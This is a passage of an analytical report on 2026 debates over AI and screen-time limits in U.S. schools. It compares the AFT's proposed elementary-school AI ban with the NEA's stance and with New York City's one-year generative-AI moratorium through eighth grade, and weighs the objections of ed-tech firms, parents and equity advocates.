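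Amira's white paper, also from May, was mainly an attack on state limits on screen time. Boden proposed sorting software into passive and active. With passive software, the child receives content, for example by watching a video, picking an answer from a list or dragging objects across a screen. With active software, the child performs the skill, and the program assesses the attempt and adjusts. She complained that a 45-minute cap treats a child watching YouTube the same as a child reading aloud to a tutor. The distinction is useful, but it also puts many of Amira's competitors in the passive category. Boden thought it reasonable that rivals had begun to present their products as "intentional", but said that this sidestepped the harder question of what the child is doing and whether the company can show that it works.

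### The trade bodies, and a letter the AFT had signed

Three organisations spoke for the wider field, and all objected to limiting screen use by the minute. In April, before Weingarten's speech, the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 ed-tech companies, told Vermont senators that the right question was what pupils were doing on their screens (SIIA, 2026). In June Richard Culatta, head of the educators' association ISTE+ASCD, said in Klein (2026), *Tech Backlash Prompts Responses From Leader of Top Ed-Tech Group*, that schools should have limits "based on quality, not based on the clock". He counted 414 state bills to restrict technology and told people in his field not to dismiss the backlash as the work of "crunchy parents who have too much time on their hands".

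The Consortium for School Networking (CoSN), whose members run technology for school districts, followed in August with a guide for district leaders. Its board chair, Stacy Hawthorne, told K-12 Dive that half an hour of SpongeBob was half an hour too much, but half an hour programming a temperature gauge for a community garden was probably too little. CoSN's *From Screen Time Mandates to Purposeful Technology Policies and Guidance* (2026) describes five pupils at screens: one scrolls through social media, one uses text-to-speech, one works on a group project, one takes a state test and one gets extra help from an adaptive program. CoSN argues that a rule that counts all five alike will not give families what they are asking for.

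That is a good argument against a daily cap, but the AFT had instead proposed rules based on a child's grade or age. To oppose those rules, the trade bodies would also have to argue that age is a poor guide, which CoSN does not believe. CoSN's guide sets different expectations for each band of grades and aims to protect "analog and relational learning" in the early ones. Both CoSN and the AFT think a six-year-old should have less technology at school than a sixteen-year-old, though they disagree about how much a six-year-old should have.

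In January, CoSN (2026) and 16 other organisations, including the AFT and the NEA, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee before its hearing on children's screen time, where Horvath testified. "Pulling back on educational technology would leave students less prepared", they warned, and they asked that decisions stay with local educators and families. But four months later, Weingarten was quoting Horvath and asking for no screens below third grade.

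Her explanation to NBC News survives in a rewritten copy, NBC News Clone's *Teachers union president calls for limits on AI and screen time*. She said her thinking had changed as she talked to parents and teachers and as her staff gathered research on attention spans. She was alarmed by the number of parents planning to opt their children out of screens, which could leave a teacher with a class split in half. "How would anybody be able to teach?" she asked. This practical reason for having one rule for everybody does not depend on Horvath's statistics.

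### The case against an age rule

Lisa Nielsen, who has worked in public schools as a teacher and administrator since 1997, gave the most direct reply to the AFT. In *Devices Down Is the Wrong Goal*, published in Tech & Learning on 2 June, she went through the union's ten points one at a time. She liked many of them, including the privacy standard and the independent research. She also saw "a real argument" for the tax, provided the money did not flow back to the same companies with little oversight.

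Nielsen's main complaint was that the union was blaming the device for bad teaching. "A drill-and-kill worksheet on a Chromebook is still a worksheet," she wrote. Weingarten also attacked "drill-and-kill" in her own speech, according to the AFT, and called active learning "the antidote to cognitive offloading". Her case for the elementary rule is instead that young children need to practise persistence and getting on with people. Even a well-designed tutor can take up time that a child would have spent with a teacher or classmates.

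Boden's paper partly supports this. She cites the American Academy of Pediatrics, which dropped fixed screen-time limits in January 2026 and now tells families to ask what a screen displaces. If a child would otherwise be reading aloud to a teacher, Amira displaces something valuable. But in a class of 25 with one teacher, most children will be reading silently at any given moment, and the union's argument is much weaker for them.

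Several critics said a blanket rule would take away tools that work. Culatta described a severely dyslexic student who was about to graduate at the top of his class and said he would have dropped out without technology. The student's district was withdrawing that technology from new ninth-graders. His story is a fair criticism of the district but not of the AFT's plan, which would let ninth-graders keep their devices and makes an exception to its screen rule for younger children with special needs. Weingarten told NBC that any limits must be flexible enough for these children.

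Hawthorne's objection is harder to answer. She said that if only one child in the room may use text-to-speech, everyone else will know that the child has a disability. The AFT's exception lets that child use the device, but the child would still be the only one who has it. Nielsen made a similar point and added that some children without a formal diagnosis also benefit from such tools.

The plan also rules out online tests through second grade, while CoSN wants districts to protect "universal screeners", the short tests that schools give every child to find those who are struggling. Amira sells one that listens to a child read and reports, among other things, a risk of dyslexia. According to Boden, this used to require a trained specialist to sit with one child at a time. A school that followed the AFT's plan would need those specialists again, and the money to pay them. The wording also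 allows a school to treat finding dyslexia early as a "compelling reason" for an exception, which seems sensible.

On AI literacy, Nielsen wrote that "avoidance is not preparation." She accepted that young children should not use AI freely, but wanted them to learn what it is for and how to question it before anyone gives it to them. The AFT's rule permits most of that, because it stops pupils from using AI but not teachers from talking about it. A second-grade teacher can show the class a chatbot's silly answer on paper and ask what is wrong with it. Supervised use would begin after elementary school.

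The signatories of the January letter had pointed out that employers increasingly expect staff to be fluent with AI. But a child who starts second grade in 2026 will finish high school in 2037, and knowing how to use a 2026 chatbot is unlikely to get anyone a job by then. One company in the industry had already sided with the union on this point. In a March press release for National AI Literacy Day, Amira Learning (2026) called AI literacy "a luxury" for children who cannot yet read at grade level. Amira wanted schools to use AI to teach reading and to leave lessons about AI until later.

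CoSN also worries that bans will push children onto their own phones and accounts, where no school filters the content or checks the privacy terms. This may well happen with teenagers, but it is less of a worry with six-year-olds. It is also as much an argument for better protection at home as for chatbots at school. The AFT's proposed ban on companion chatbots extends beyond schools, so the union is at least trying to deal with the worst of the products used at home.

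Khan and Nielsen both ended by arguing that a school ban would be unfair, because richer families would keep paying for tutors and software. Khan called such a ban "a velvet rope disguised as caution tape". Boden made the same case, noting that three-quarters of the pupils in Amira's Louisiana study were economically disadvantaged. Jones and Beam pointed to 2018 press reports of the opposite pattern, in which affluent families paid to keep screens out of their children's classrooms while public schools handed out devices.

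Both things can be true, since the same parents may buy a tutoring app and choose a school without tablets. But the fairness argument depends on poorer or weaker pupils using the software once they have it. The trials by Robinson and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they will, since the pupils who used the tutor tended to be the stronger readers.

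## How parents' groups and other unions replied, May to August 2026

The parents' groups that had campaigned hardest against AI in schools seem to have said little about Weingarten's speech. Statements on it are hard to find from Fairplay, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, or two other national groups, ParentsTogether and the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition. Fairplay and the Parent Coalition had already published their own demands, which went further than the AFT's. Both Fairplay's plan and the union's would bar third-graders from using chatbots at school, but Fairplay's would also bar tenth-graders for at least five years, while the union's would let them use chatbots under a teacher's supervision.

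The AFT's plan would have addressed only some of the complaints Leonie Haimson made in April. After the City Hall rally, Haimson (2026) wrote that New York City's education department had put Google's Gemini chatbot on its website for teachers and was encouraging them to assign it to pupils. At the rally, she told a story about Gemini and a friend's ten-year-old son. The AFT's elementary rule would probably keep Gemini away from a child that age, but it would not stop the city from signing new AI contracts for its middle and high schools, as her moratorium would. In her slides for the campaign, *Why we need a moratorium on use of AI*, Haimson (2026) also pointed out that ed-tech companies had built chatbots into many of their existing programs, so a school may have AI without having chosen it.

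Haimson said the outrage among New York parents was as great as any she had seen in 25 years of work on education, according to the National Education Policy Center. Nicki Petrossi, a co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Walker in September that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this". One parent had complained to her that a school was asking a five-year-old "who still believes in the Tooth Fairy" to interact with chatbots.

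### What a survey of parents found

The National Parents Union, an advocacy group rather than a labour union, surveyed 1,527 parents of public-school pupils between 28 May and 1 June. *Parents Don’t Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use* (Prothero, 2026) reported that three-quarters of the parents wanted schools to set daily limits on screen time. Three-quarters also said that their own schools used computers and tablets about the right amount, so at least half must have given both answers. A parent can be content with today's level and still want a rule to stop it rising. Only 1% wanted no screen time at all.

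Of the parents, 63% said schools should focus in the coming year on teaching pupils to use AI effectively, and half thought AI skills would be essential or very important to their child's career. Large majorities wanted schools to tell them when their child used AI or when anyone shared their child's work with it. Only a third gave their school an A for having a clear policy on technology and AI.

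Keri Rodrigues, the group's president, took the results as support for "guardrails and real safety rules on AI" and for openness with families. She did not want schools to choose between keeping children safe and preparing them for work. These figures count against Fairplay's pause, which would keep sixteen-year-olds from using generative AI in class. They are much less informative about the AFT's elementary rule, because Prothero gave no separate results for parents of young children, and parents who want a teenager to learn to use AI may not want the same for a six-year-old.

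### Parental consent

Jones and Beam, the Georgetown researchers, wrote about the speech both as academics and as mothers of young children. They liked much of it but found nothing in its ten points that would give parents the "real say" Weingarten said they should have. The White House's AI framework, published in March, did not mention parental consent either. Meanwhile, families were suing the companies behind i-Ready and IXL, two widely used learning programs, for using children's data without their parents' permission.

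The AFT's convention turned the plan into a long resolution in July but did not fill this gap. The resolution mentions consent only from workers whose writing or other work has gone into AI systems.

Teachers' unions have a practical reason to be wary of letting each family decide. A Vermont bill would have let parents opt their children out of technology at school. The state's teachers' union, an NEA affiliate, opposed it because teachers would have to prepare digital and paper versions of every assignment, according to Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026). Weingarten had the same worry about classes split in half and proposed one rule for everybody. That suits parents who dislike AI but gives those who want the reading tutor no more say than before.

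### The money from AI companies

Some critics distrusted the union whatever it proposed. On the day of the speech, *Devices Down, America Down*, a post in the Restore Childhood newsletter, argued that the new policy "lines up perfectly" with a "China First" agenda. It linked the policy to something Weingarten's allies in Congress had done two months earlier, but policies can align without being connected.

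A better objection concerned the $23 million for the Academy. Emily Cherkin, who helped write Fairplay's statement, and Denise Champney had raised it in early 2026, before the speech. *An Uncomfortable Union* (Cherkin and Champney, 2026) compared the arrangement to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction. They thought the companies' real aim was to replace teachers, which made the partnerships a "strategic error" for any union. The AFT had received almost $11 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, but after members objected to the foundation's influence on how schools evaluate teachers, Weingarten announced that the union was cutting ties. Cherkin and Champney wanted the unions to do the same with AI companies.

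In September 2025, two UFT chapter leaders, who represent the union's members in their schools, also complained that the AFT had launched the Academy with little input from ordinary members. One of them hand-delivered the complaint, *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (DeAngelis, 2025), to UFT headquarters, along with a copy of *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao.

Weingarten replied that the companies had kept out of the curriculum and that unions in other trades regularly make such arrangements. Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) reports that she compared the Academy with the centres that train carpenters and electricians, where "the corporations actually come to the union" to create standards. The comparison is limited because a building contractor who pays to train carpenters wants to employ good ones, while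 OpenAI does not employ schoolteachers and would like to sell software to the districts that do.

In her June column for members, *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning*, Weingarten also argued that nobody else would act. She wrote that hoping for help from the Trump administration was "like waiting for Godot" and that too many state education leaders were "keeping their heads down".

The speech is only limited evidence that the companies had not bought the union's silence. Few sponsors pay to have someone propose a tax on them, but the companies with the most to lose from an elementary ban, Khan Academy and Amira, do not fund the Academy. A sceptic could fairly ask whether the AFT would have been as firm about high schools, where a ban would cost its partners more.

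### New York's state union

New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the AFT's state affiliate and the UFT's parent body, was the first teachers' union to respond. Its 82-member board passed a resolution on the weekend after the speech, and NYSUT (2026) announced it on 31 May. In September the AFT named NYSUT among those that had adopted "a similar framework" to Weingarten's.

NYSUT's position was similar to the AFT's but differed in the details. The AFT wanted no screens through second grade. NYSUT objected to "one-to-one" devices, meaning a tablet or laptop for each child, so a class could still watch a film together. According to MeriTalk SLG, a trade news site, NYSUT made exceptions for documented needs such as translation or special education. The AFT's exception for a "compelling reason" could cover almost anything. NYSUT also wanted pupils of all ages to be able to take tests on paper.

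NYSUT's AI rule may differ more from the AFT's. *New York teachers union calls for aggressive limits on AI and screens*, a Chalkbeat report that survives as a repost on Spill, says the ban on student-facing AI applies to "these young learners", apparently those in prekindergarten through second grade. If so, a fourth-grader could keep an AI tutor under NYSUT's policy but would lose it under the AFT's. The report also says NYSUT would prohibit "AI chatbots" for everyone under 16, which would be far stricter than the AFT's ban on companion chatbots. The phrase is probably shorthand for companion chatbots, since Chalkbeat later described the AFT's own rule in the same way.

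Four days is very little time for NYSUT's 82-member board to write a policy from scratch. J. Philippe Abraham of NYSUT also sits on the AFT's executive council, so the two unions could easily have prepared their positions together. Whether or not they did, NYSUT's vote is poor evidence that the speech persuaded anyone outside the AFT. In *To our members*, a letter sent that summer, NYSUT's leaders argued mainly from the state's new phone ban, which they said had made classrooms calmer and got pupils talking to each other again. But unlike phones, which distracted pupils from lessons, an AI tutor is meant to be part of the lesson.

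### The AFT convention

The ten points were Weingarten's proposal until 18 July, when the AFT's biennial convention in Washington made them union policy. Sparks (2026) reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* that more than 3,000 delegates attended and that they also re-elected Weingarten to a tenth two-year term.

Four resolutions on AI had reached the convention. One, from the Ohio Nurses Association, was about AI in healthcare. Of the other three, the union's executive council sponsored No. 49, the Washington Teachers' Union sponsored No. 50 and the Illinois Federation of Teachers sponsored No. 51, according to the book of proposals sent out beforehand (AFT, 2026).

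The Washington local, which represents teachers in the capital, complained in a text printed in the AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026) that the union had grown too close to companies whose "thinly veiled sales pitches" were "corrupting the image and credibility of our union". It said this made it harder to demand strict regulation, and it asked the AFT to push for AI use "to be blocked" until such regulation was in place. The demand had no age limit and no exception for teachers, so it went beyond even Fairplay's pause. The local also thought schools were using AI to cover up a shortage of time and staff, and it wanted the union to work on reducing workloads instead of promoting tools.

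The Illinois federation took a much milder position. It saw possible benefits in AI if schools adopted it together with workers and families, but wanted people to keep control of grading, curriculum, discipline and hiring.

Neither resolution seems to have reached a vote. The committee that handled all three recommended No. 49, and under its report that recommendation precluded the other two. Only No. 49 appears in the AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026). No. 49 commits the union to oppose student-facing AI in elementary schools and to promote the Academy as "a trusted, educator-led initiative". Delegates who wanted the ban without the Academy would have had to amend the resolution, so we cannot tell from the vote how many members support the partnerships.

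The final text of the AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* includes a clause, missing from the committee's draft, that comes almost word for word from Illinois's No. 51. In it, the AFT opposes adopting "unnecessary, unsafe or untested AI systems" without consultation, and promises to fight for workers' right to refuse them and to defend anyone punished for doing so. The Washington local had also asked for support for members who opt out. The clause commits the union to help, but it gives teachers who refuse an AI grading tool no new legal protection.

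In other places the resolution changed the May plan slightly:

- The exception to the screen rule now covers "students with disabilities or other compelling educational needs". The elementary AI rule still has no exception, although it is the very next clause.
- In May, educators had to supervise all AI that older pupils used. The resolution asks for "strict guardrails" and mentions supervision only for "digital literacy initiatives", which is looser.
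- The tech tax would now also fall on data centres and "large-scale automation systems", and would pay for schools, retraining, pensions, healthcare and housing, among other things. It still has no rate.
- The union added binding environmental limits on AI infrastructure, including its use of water and energy.

### AI in teachers' contracts

A resolution binds only the union, while a contract also binds the school district. No. 49 calls for an enforceable right to negotiate over the whole life of an AI system, from evaluation and purchase to monitoring. A local with that right could challenge an AI tutor before the district bought it. No. 49 also calls for employers not to let AI affect hiring, discipline, workload or pay without negotiated protections.

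The St. Paul teachers' new contract already included some language on AI. Leah Van Dassor, the president of their union, explained its purpose but not its terms to Sparks in May. She said she would welcome AI that made her job faster, "but only as long as people are still making the deep decisions". She wanted to know what the safeguards were and "where is this leading?"

These are mostly concerns about teachers' work. The elementary ban is about what pupils use, which many districts would regard as a matter for management rather than bargaining. Contracts are therefore a more promising way to win teachers the right to refuse AI grading than to keep Khanmigo out of third grade. In its resolution, the Washington local asked for clauses against replacing experienced educators with AI, which are much closer to what unions usually negotiate.

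### The NEA

The NEA seems to have no rule like the AFT's for young pupils. Its main position is a policy statement that delegates approved by voice vote on 4 July 2024. Such statements are permanent, according to Education Week (2024). The statement's first principle is that "students and educators must remain at the center of education". In the union's announcement, Becky Pringle, then the NEA's president, called AI "a permanent fixture in our communities and schools" (NEA, 2024).

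At that point the two unions held similar positions. The AFT's convention that summer passed a resolution calling for "transparency, accountability, corporate responsibility" and respect for intellectual property, Education Week (2024) reported. Both unions also signed the January 2026 letter defending classroom technology. They diverged when Weingarten proposed a grade-based ban and the NEA did not follow.

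The NEA had an early chance to reply at its assembly in Denver, which opened five weeks after the speech. The AI proposal that delegates had approved by the third day was about teachers' reputations. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union Approves New Fund to Help Immigrant Teachers*, reports that Callie Day, a middle-school teacher from Arkansas, asked the union to draft model policies to protect educators and pupils from discipline caused by "AI-related identity theft". Supporters worried that teachers could lose their jobs over deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings, before anyone found out the truth. The union's account of the full meeting, NEA (2026), does not mention AI.

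| Issue | AFT | NEA |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' own use of AI in elementary school | Opposes it | No known ban |
| Screens through second grade | Opposes them, with exceptions | No known ban |
| Older pupils | Guardrails, and no companion chatbots before 16 | Pringle wanted pupils to "have agency" and not be "passive users" |
| Teachers | Should train to use AI, and may refuse untested systems | Must stay at the centre of education |
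| Money from AI companies | $23 million over five years, from three companies | $325,000 from Microsoft |
| AI vote in July 2026 | The May plan, with additions | Model policies on AI identity theft |

The NEA's delegates were short of money and turned down several proposals because of the cost, including some they did not otherwise oppose, so the union's silence does not show that it opposed the ban. Its leadership was also changing. Delegates elected Princess Moss to succeed Pringle from September and made Noel Candelaria, who had chaired the task force behind the 2024 statement, vice president. They also gave Cecily Myart-Cruz, the president of the Los Angeles teachers' union, a seat on the executive committee. She was already on the AFT's executive council, which had sponsored the resolution containing the elementary ban.

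### What teachers think

Many teachers seem to want to use AI themselves but worry about their pupils using it, which is roughly the AFT's position. *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reports that teachers at an Academy workshop in May said AI looked promising for planning lessons but might undermine pupils' thinking. These teachers had chosen to attend AI training, so teachers elsewhere may be warier.

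Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches history at a New York City high school, tells her students that if they rely on AI for critical thinking, "you're never going to have it". But she told Sparks that "we need to work with these companies" and "teach kids how to use it", because her students use it anyway. She and the Washington local both belong to the AFT and both see a danger in AI, but they disagree about almost everything else. Her students are teenagers, however, and nothing she said conflicts with a ban in elementary schools.

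A national poll of teachers by NPR and Ipsos has the same limitation. Walker reported its figures in September, without the sample size or any breakdown by grade:

- 57% said AI makes it harder to judge what students actually know.
- 55% said students mostly use it as a shortcut to avoid work.
- 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to build.

These majorities are not large, and the complaints apply more to older students who write essays than to six-year-olds learning to read. The poll supports the AFT's general worry about offloading, but it does not show whether teachers want a ban in the early grades. More than half of respondents also said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle AI.

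## New York City's one-year moratorium, September 2026

Teachers in New York City's public schools had draft guidance on AI from 24 March 2026, but most of it was about their own work. The draft classed uses of AI as green, yellow or red. Green uses included brainstorming lesson plans and drafting routine messages. Yellow uses, such as finding trends in pupils' data, needed a professional's review. Red uses were forbidden and included any decision about a pupil, such as grades, discipline and special education plans. Pupils' own use of AI was classed as yellow but received very little attention, as Chalkbeat reported in *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026).

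An outside council had advised the city on the draft, and its members included Google, OpenAI and other companies that hoped for contracts. The city did not let its own Data Privacy Working Group comment before publication, according to *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (2026), an analysis by the civic-technology group BetaNYC.

### From the draft to the ban

The public had 45 days to comment. By the deadline on 8 May the city had received more than 6,000 comments, 48% of them from educators and 42% from parents. Campaigners had also taken their petition for a two-year moratorium to Ailish Brady, an education adviser at City Hall, according to Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). Brady explained the details of the ban to reporters in September.

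Kamar Samuels, who became schools chancellor in January, began to retreat on 27 April, when he halted plans for an AI-focused high school in Manhattan, according to a New York Times report reposted by prorevnews (2026). On 26 May, the day before Weingarten's speech, he said of the March draft at Bank Street College of Education that "we missed the mark". He said he had thought people were afraid of AI, but came to see that they were angry and distrusted both public institutions and ed-tech companies. He added that the city was "looking very closely" at restricting AI for the youngest pupils, particularly those aged three to five.

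GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reported that 29 of the City Council's 51 members signed a letter in June asking for a pause. In the letter, Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026), the members complained that Google's Gemini prompted children as early as third grade to use AI when they wrote or drew pictures. A spokesperson for the school system told News 12 that "the prior administration hit the gas on AI without genuine family engagement". That was a little unfair, since the March draft came out almost three months into Mamdani's own term.

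At a council hearing later that month, officials struggled to say how many schools used AI products, or which ones, because schools buy much of their software themselves. They also postponed the final guidance, which they had promised for June. According to BetaNYC, they cited the roughly 6,500 comments received by then and a "shifting national conversation".

On 6 July Samuels asked principals to stop buying software until the guidance was ready, as Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) reported. The freeze lasted nearly two months. Software that a school needed to open was supposed to be exempt, but several principals could not get an answer about what qualified. Two weeks before term, some were still unable to renew electronic gradebooks and digital hall passes, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC schools head toward first day without gradebooks and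 other software* (2026).

Mamdani and Samuels announced the policy on 2 September, eight days before school started. Its outline was already public because *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) had described the contents of a leaked presentation the night before.

### Ages, exceptions and screens

The moratorium bars pupils in 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade from using generative AI at school. It covers nearly 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the school system, and lasts for the 2026–27 school year. Mamdani said he would extend or amend it depending on the results.

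The moratorium applies only to generative AI, according to *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, the city's policy page for families. A maths program that chose exercises based on a child's earlier answers, without generating text, could therefore stay in a New York third-grade classroom, though the AFT's wording, "no student-facing AI", would exclude it.

Children with disabilities keep any assistive technology in their individual education plans. Brady's example was eye-tracking software, which lets a pupil with severe cerebral palsy type by looking at letters. Pupils learning English also keep the tools they need, such as an app the city built to translate between them, their teachers and their parents. The AFT's elementary rule has no exceptions like these, and the city was right to include them.

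BetaNYC also listed e-books, coding software and some tests as exempt from the AI ban, but the city's policy page exempts them from the screen-time limits instead. A fourth-grader could exceed the daily limit while using a coding program, but the program presumably still couldn't include a chatbot.

The screen limits themselves get weaker as children get older:

- From 2-K through second grade, pupils may not use individual devices in class.
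- In grades 3 to 5, the city recommends no more than 30 minutes a day.
- In grades 6 to 8, it recommends no more than 45 minutes a day.
- High schools have no limit.

Only the first of these is a rule. Teachers of any grade can still show the whole class material on a smart board, and tests and remote-learning days do not count towards the limits.

The policy bans companion chatbots in every grade, including high school. This is the only part of the policy that applies to every pupil. The press release *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) mentions the ban in one sentence and doesn't explain it. BetaNYC noted that the city also blocks ChatGPT, Claude and similar services for pupils of all ages.

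The rules for teachers changed very little from March. Teachers may use city-approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate material and write messages. They may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour, decide whether a pupil moves up a grade or counsel a pupil in crisis. Schools and staff also may not accept free software that would normally cost money, which might rule out Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic gives away.

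The policy gives teachers no new help with pupils who use AI to cheat at home, the issue many of them most wanted to know about in March. When a reporter asked about it, Samuels said that schools had been dealing with the problem for years and that conversations with parents would be important.

### What high schools may do

Mamdani said at the announcement that "it would be irresponsible not to prepare our children" for a world with AI. Most pupils get two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and risks, and how it may affect careers. Pupils on vocational courses take a longer course on AI, and may also use AI tools under a teacher's supervision if the work calls for it.

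The city also approved five pilots. They can involve at most 50,000 pupils, about 17% of those in high school according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026), and at most five classes in any one school. A trained educator has to supervise directly, and each pupil can take part in only one pilot. The limits on use have loosened slightly since the announcement:

| Pilot | What pupils do | Limit announced on 2 September | Expected use, late November |
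|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Explain their reasoning in maths, with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos that the teacher has chosen | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use apps made for a particular assignment and look for bias in the answers | Two assignments per marking period | 45 minutes a week, with two assignments per term |
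| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Design AI solutions to problems in their community | One period a week | One period a week |

In September the city capped several of these figures with the words "no more than", but by late November it was calling the figures "examples of expected usage", which does not set a limit.

Officials gave no evidence for drawing the line at ninth grade. Mamdani argued from maturity, saying that a six-year-old is too young to use a stove safely but a sixteen-year-old can learn, a comparison that doesn't address thirteen-year-olds. The high-school rule fits the trial by Bastani and colleagues quite well, since only unrestricted GPT-4 did harm there. The same trial would be a reason to test a restricted tutor in eighth grade too.

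### The city's rule beside the AFT's

| Issue | AFT, May 2026 | New York City, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in elementary school | No student-facing AI | No student-facing generative AI, with exceptions for disability and language |
| AI in middle school | Allowed if an educator supervises | Same ban as in elementary school |
| AI in high school | Allowed if an educator supervises | Five capped pilots, vocational courses and two lessons a year |
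| Companion chatbots | Total ban until at least 16, not limited to schools | Banned at school in every grade |
| Screens through second grade | None, including online tests, without a compelling reason | No individual devices, but tests are exempt |
| Screens in grades 3 to 8 | No time limit | Recommended daily limits |
| Teachers' own use | Allowed, with training | Allowed for planning and routine tasks, but not for grading |
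| Duration | No end date | One school year |

The city is stricter than the AFT with older children. Under the AFT's plan, a seventh-grader could use an AI tutor if a teacher supervised, and a high-school student could use one in any class. The city bars the seventh-grader from using one and limits the high-school student to a pilot or a vocational course. The city also named specific grades where the union had written "elementary", so staff at a school that runs from prekindergarten through eighth grade can tell which students the rules cover.

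The city is more lenient than the AFT with the youngest pupils. It still allows the online reading tests that the AFT wanted to end, and it lets a class watch a screen together. The moratorium's biggest weakness is that it lasts only one year. A company that sells reading software to elementary schools could wait it out, while the AFT's ban would force the company to find other customers.

### Who can take the credit

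In a press release the following week, the AFT quoted Weingarten as saying that New York City was "adopting our framework to ban screens and AI use in the younger years".

City officials mostly credited parents. At the press conference, council member Rita Joseph told the campaigners, "You signed petitions. You filled our inboxes. Government listened" (transcript, NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Samuels said the policy came from months of listening to teachers, families, students and researchers. The AFT came up only when a reporter asked why the union was not there. Mamdani replied that the policy had "a broad coalition behind it" and that Weingarten had issued a statement of support that morning.

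This does not settle the matter, because politicians would rather say they listened to parents than to a union, and the UFT had recently clashed with Mamdani over other policies. The dates are better evidence. Before Weingarten spoke, Samuels had halted the AI high school, admitted that the draft had failed, and said he was considering limits for the youngest pupils. She cannot have caused any of that unless she had lobbied him privately.

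The AFT president may have influenced the city's September policy. In May, Samuels was talking mainly about children aged three to five. By September he had an AI ban through eighth grade, a screen rule that stopped at second grade, as the AFT's did, and a ban on companion chatbots. Her speech could well have been part of the "shifting national conversation" that officials mentioned in June, but a majority of the council had also written to the mayor by then. The screen rule's cutoff may also reflect state testing, which begins in third grade. Chalkbeat gave this as one reason that districts around the country allow devices from that year.

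The ban in middle schools, the most ambitious part of the policy, is closer to what the parents' coalition wanted than to the AFT's plan, which doesn't include one. Kelly Clancy, who founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told The New York Times that the policy existed because parents across the city had spoken out, according to BetaNYC. Like Weingarten, she is claiming credit, but the dates support her claim better than Weingarten's.

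Elsewhere in its press release, the AFT wrote that the city had adopted "a similar framework". That is accurate, and the union should not have claimed more than that.

### Who checks the products

According to BetaNYC, UFT president Michael Mulgrew said that the policy made sense, but he wanted to know who would decide whether a product complied. He worried that it would fall to "school communities or individual educators to figure out after the fact". The city was about to remove or switch off the AI in about 38 products and had not told his members which ones.

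City Hall promised an "exhaustive review" of every piece of technology in the schools, and said it would bar any tool that was not "mission-critical to learning". The review would look at research on whether each tool worked. But the review the city runs covers only data privacy and security. In late November the city was still "committed to building" the capacity to judge a product's bias, its effect on equity and whether it helps children learn.

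Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. If sellers have to prove that their products work, the school system needs someone who can evaluate their evidence.

Asked whether anyone would face consequences for breaking the rules, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow them. The city has more control over purchases than over classroom use, because any new request for software costing less than $25,000 must now also go through its technology, legal and contracts teams. Staff can look up approved tools in an online portal, but parents have to ask the principal which tools their child is using.

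### The equity objection

Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York teacher who now runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit concerned with technology and equity, called the ban a "knee-jerk reaction" on the day it was announced, before he had seen all the details. He said that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI anyway, and that "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer" (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*).

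Khan and Nielsen had made a similar argument about bans in general, but they worried mostly that poorer children would lose tutoring. Brizard also worried that these children would not learn to use AI. Missing those skills matters little for a second-grader, who is many years from a job. It matters more for an eighth-grader, and most for a high-school student who isn't in a pilot or a vocational course. That student gets 90 minutes of lessons a year at school, while a classmate with a computer and a paid subscription at home can practise every evening. The city could address Brizard's concern most easily by adding lessons in high school, without changing the ban.

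The contrast with private education is real, at least. Alpha School, which charges close to $65,000 a year, has a campus in Manhattan's Financial District where pupils do two hours of academic work a day with AI tutoring software. The investor Bill Ackman has promoted it as a breakthrough. But Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, noted that Alpha does not have to report its results to the state, and that leaked documents showed badly structured AI-written lessons and illogical multiple-choice questions. Poor children are missing schooling that rich parents will pay for, but parents' willingness to pay doesn't show that it works.

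Gioino also counted as opponents more than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, who had signed an open letter asking for computer science and AI to be compulsory in high school. New York's ban ends before high school, so a chief executive could support both the ban and the letter's demand, though the signatories probably wanted more than the 90 minutes a year.

Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, objected to a "blanket one-year AI ban, without exceptions, on all uses through middle school". The policy has exceptions and does not cover all uses. It seems to allow one of Buery's examples, teachers using AI to write lessons for parents to do with their children at home. His other example is faster feedback on classwork. Teachers may not grade with AI, but the city has not made clear whether that rule covers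 comments without a grade.

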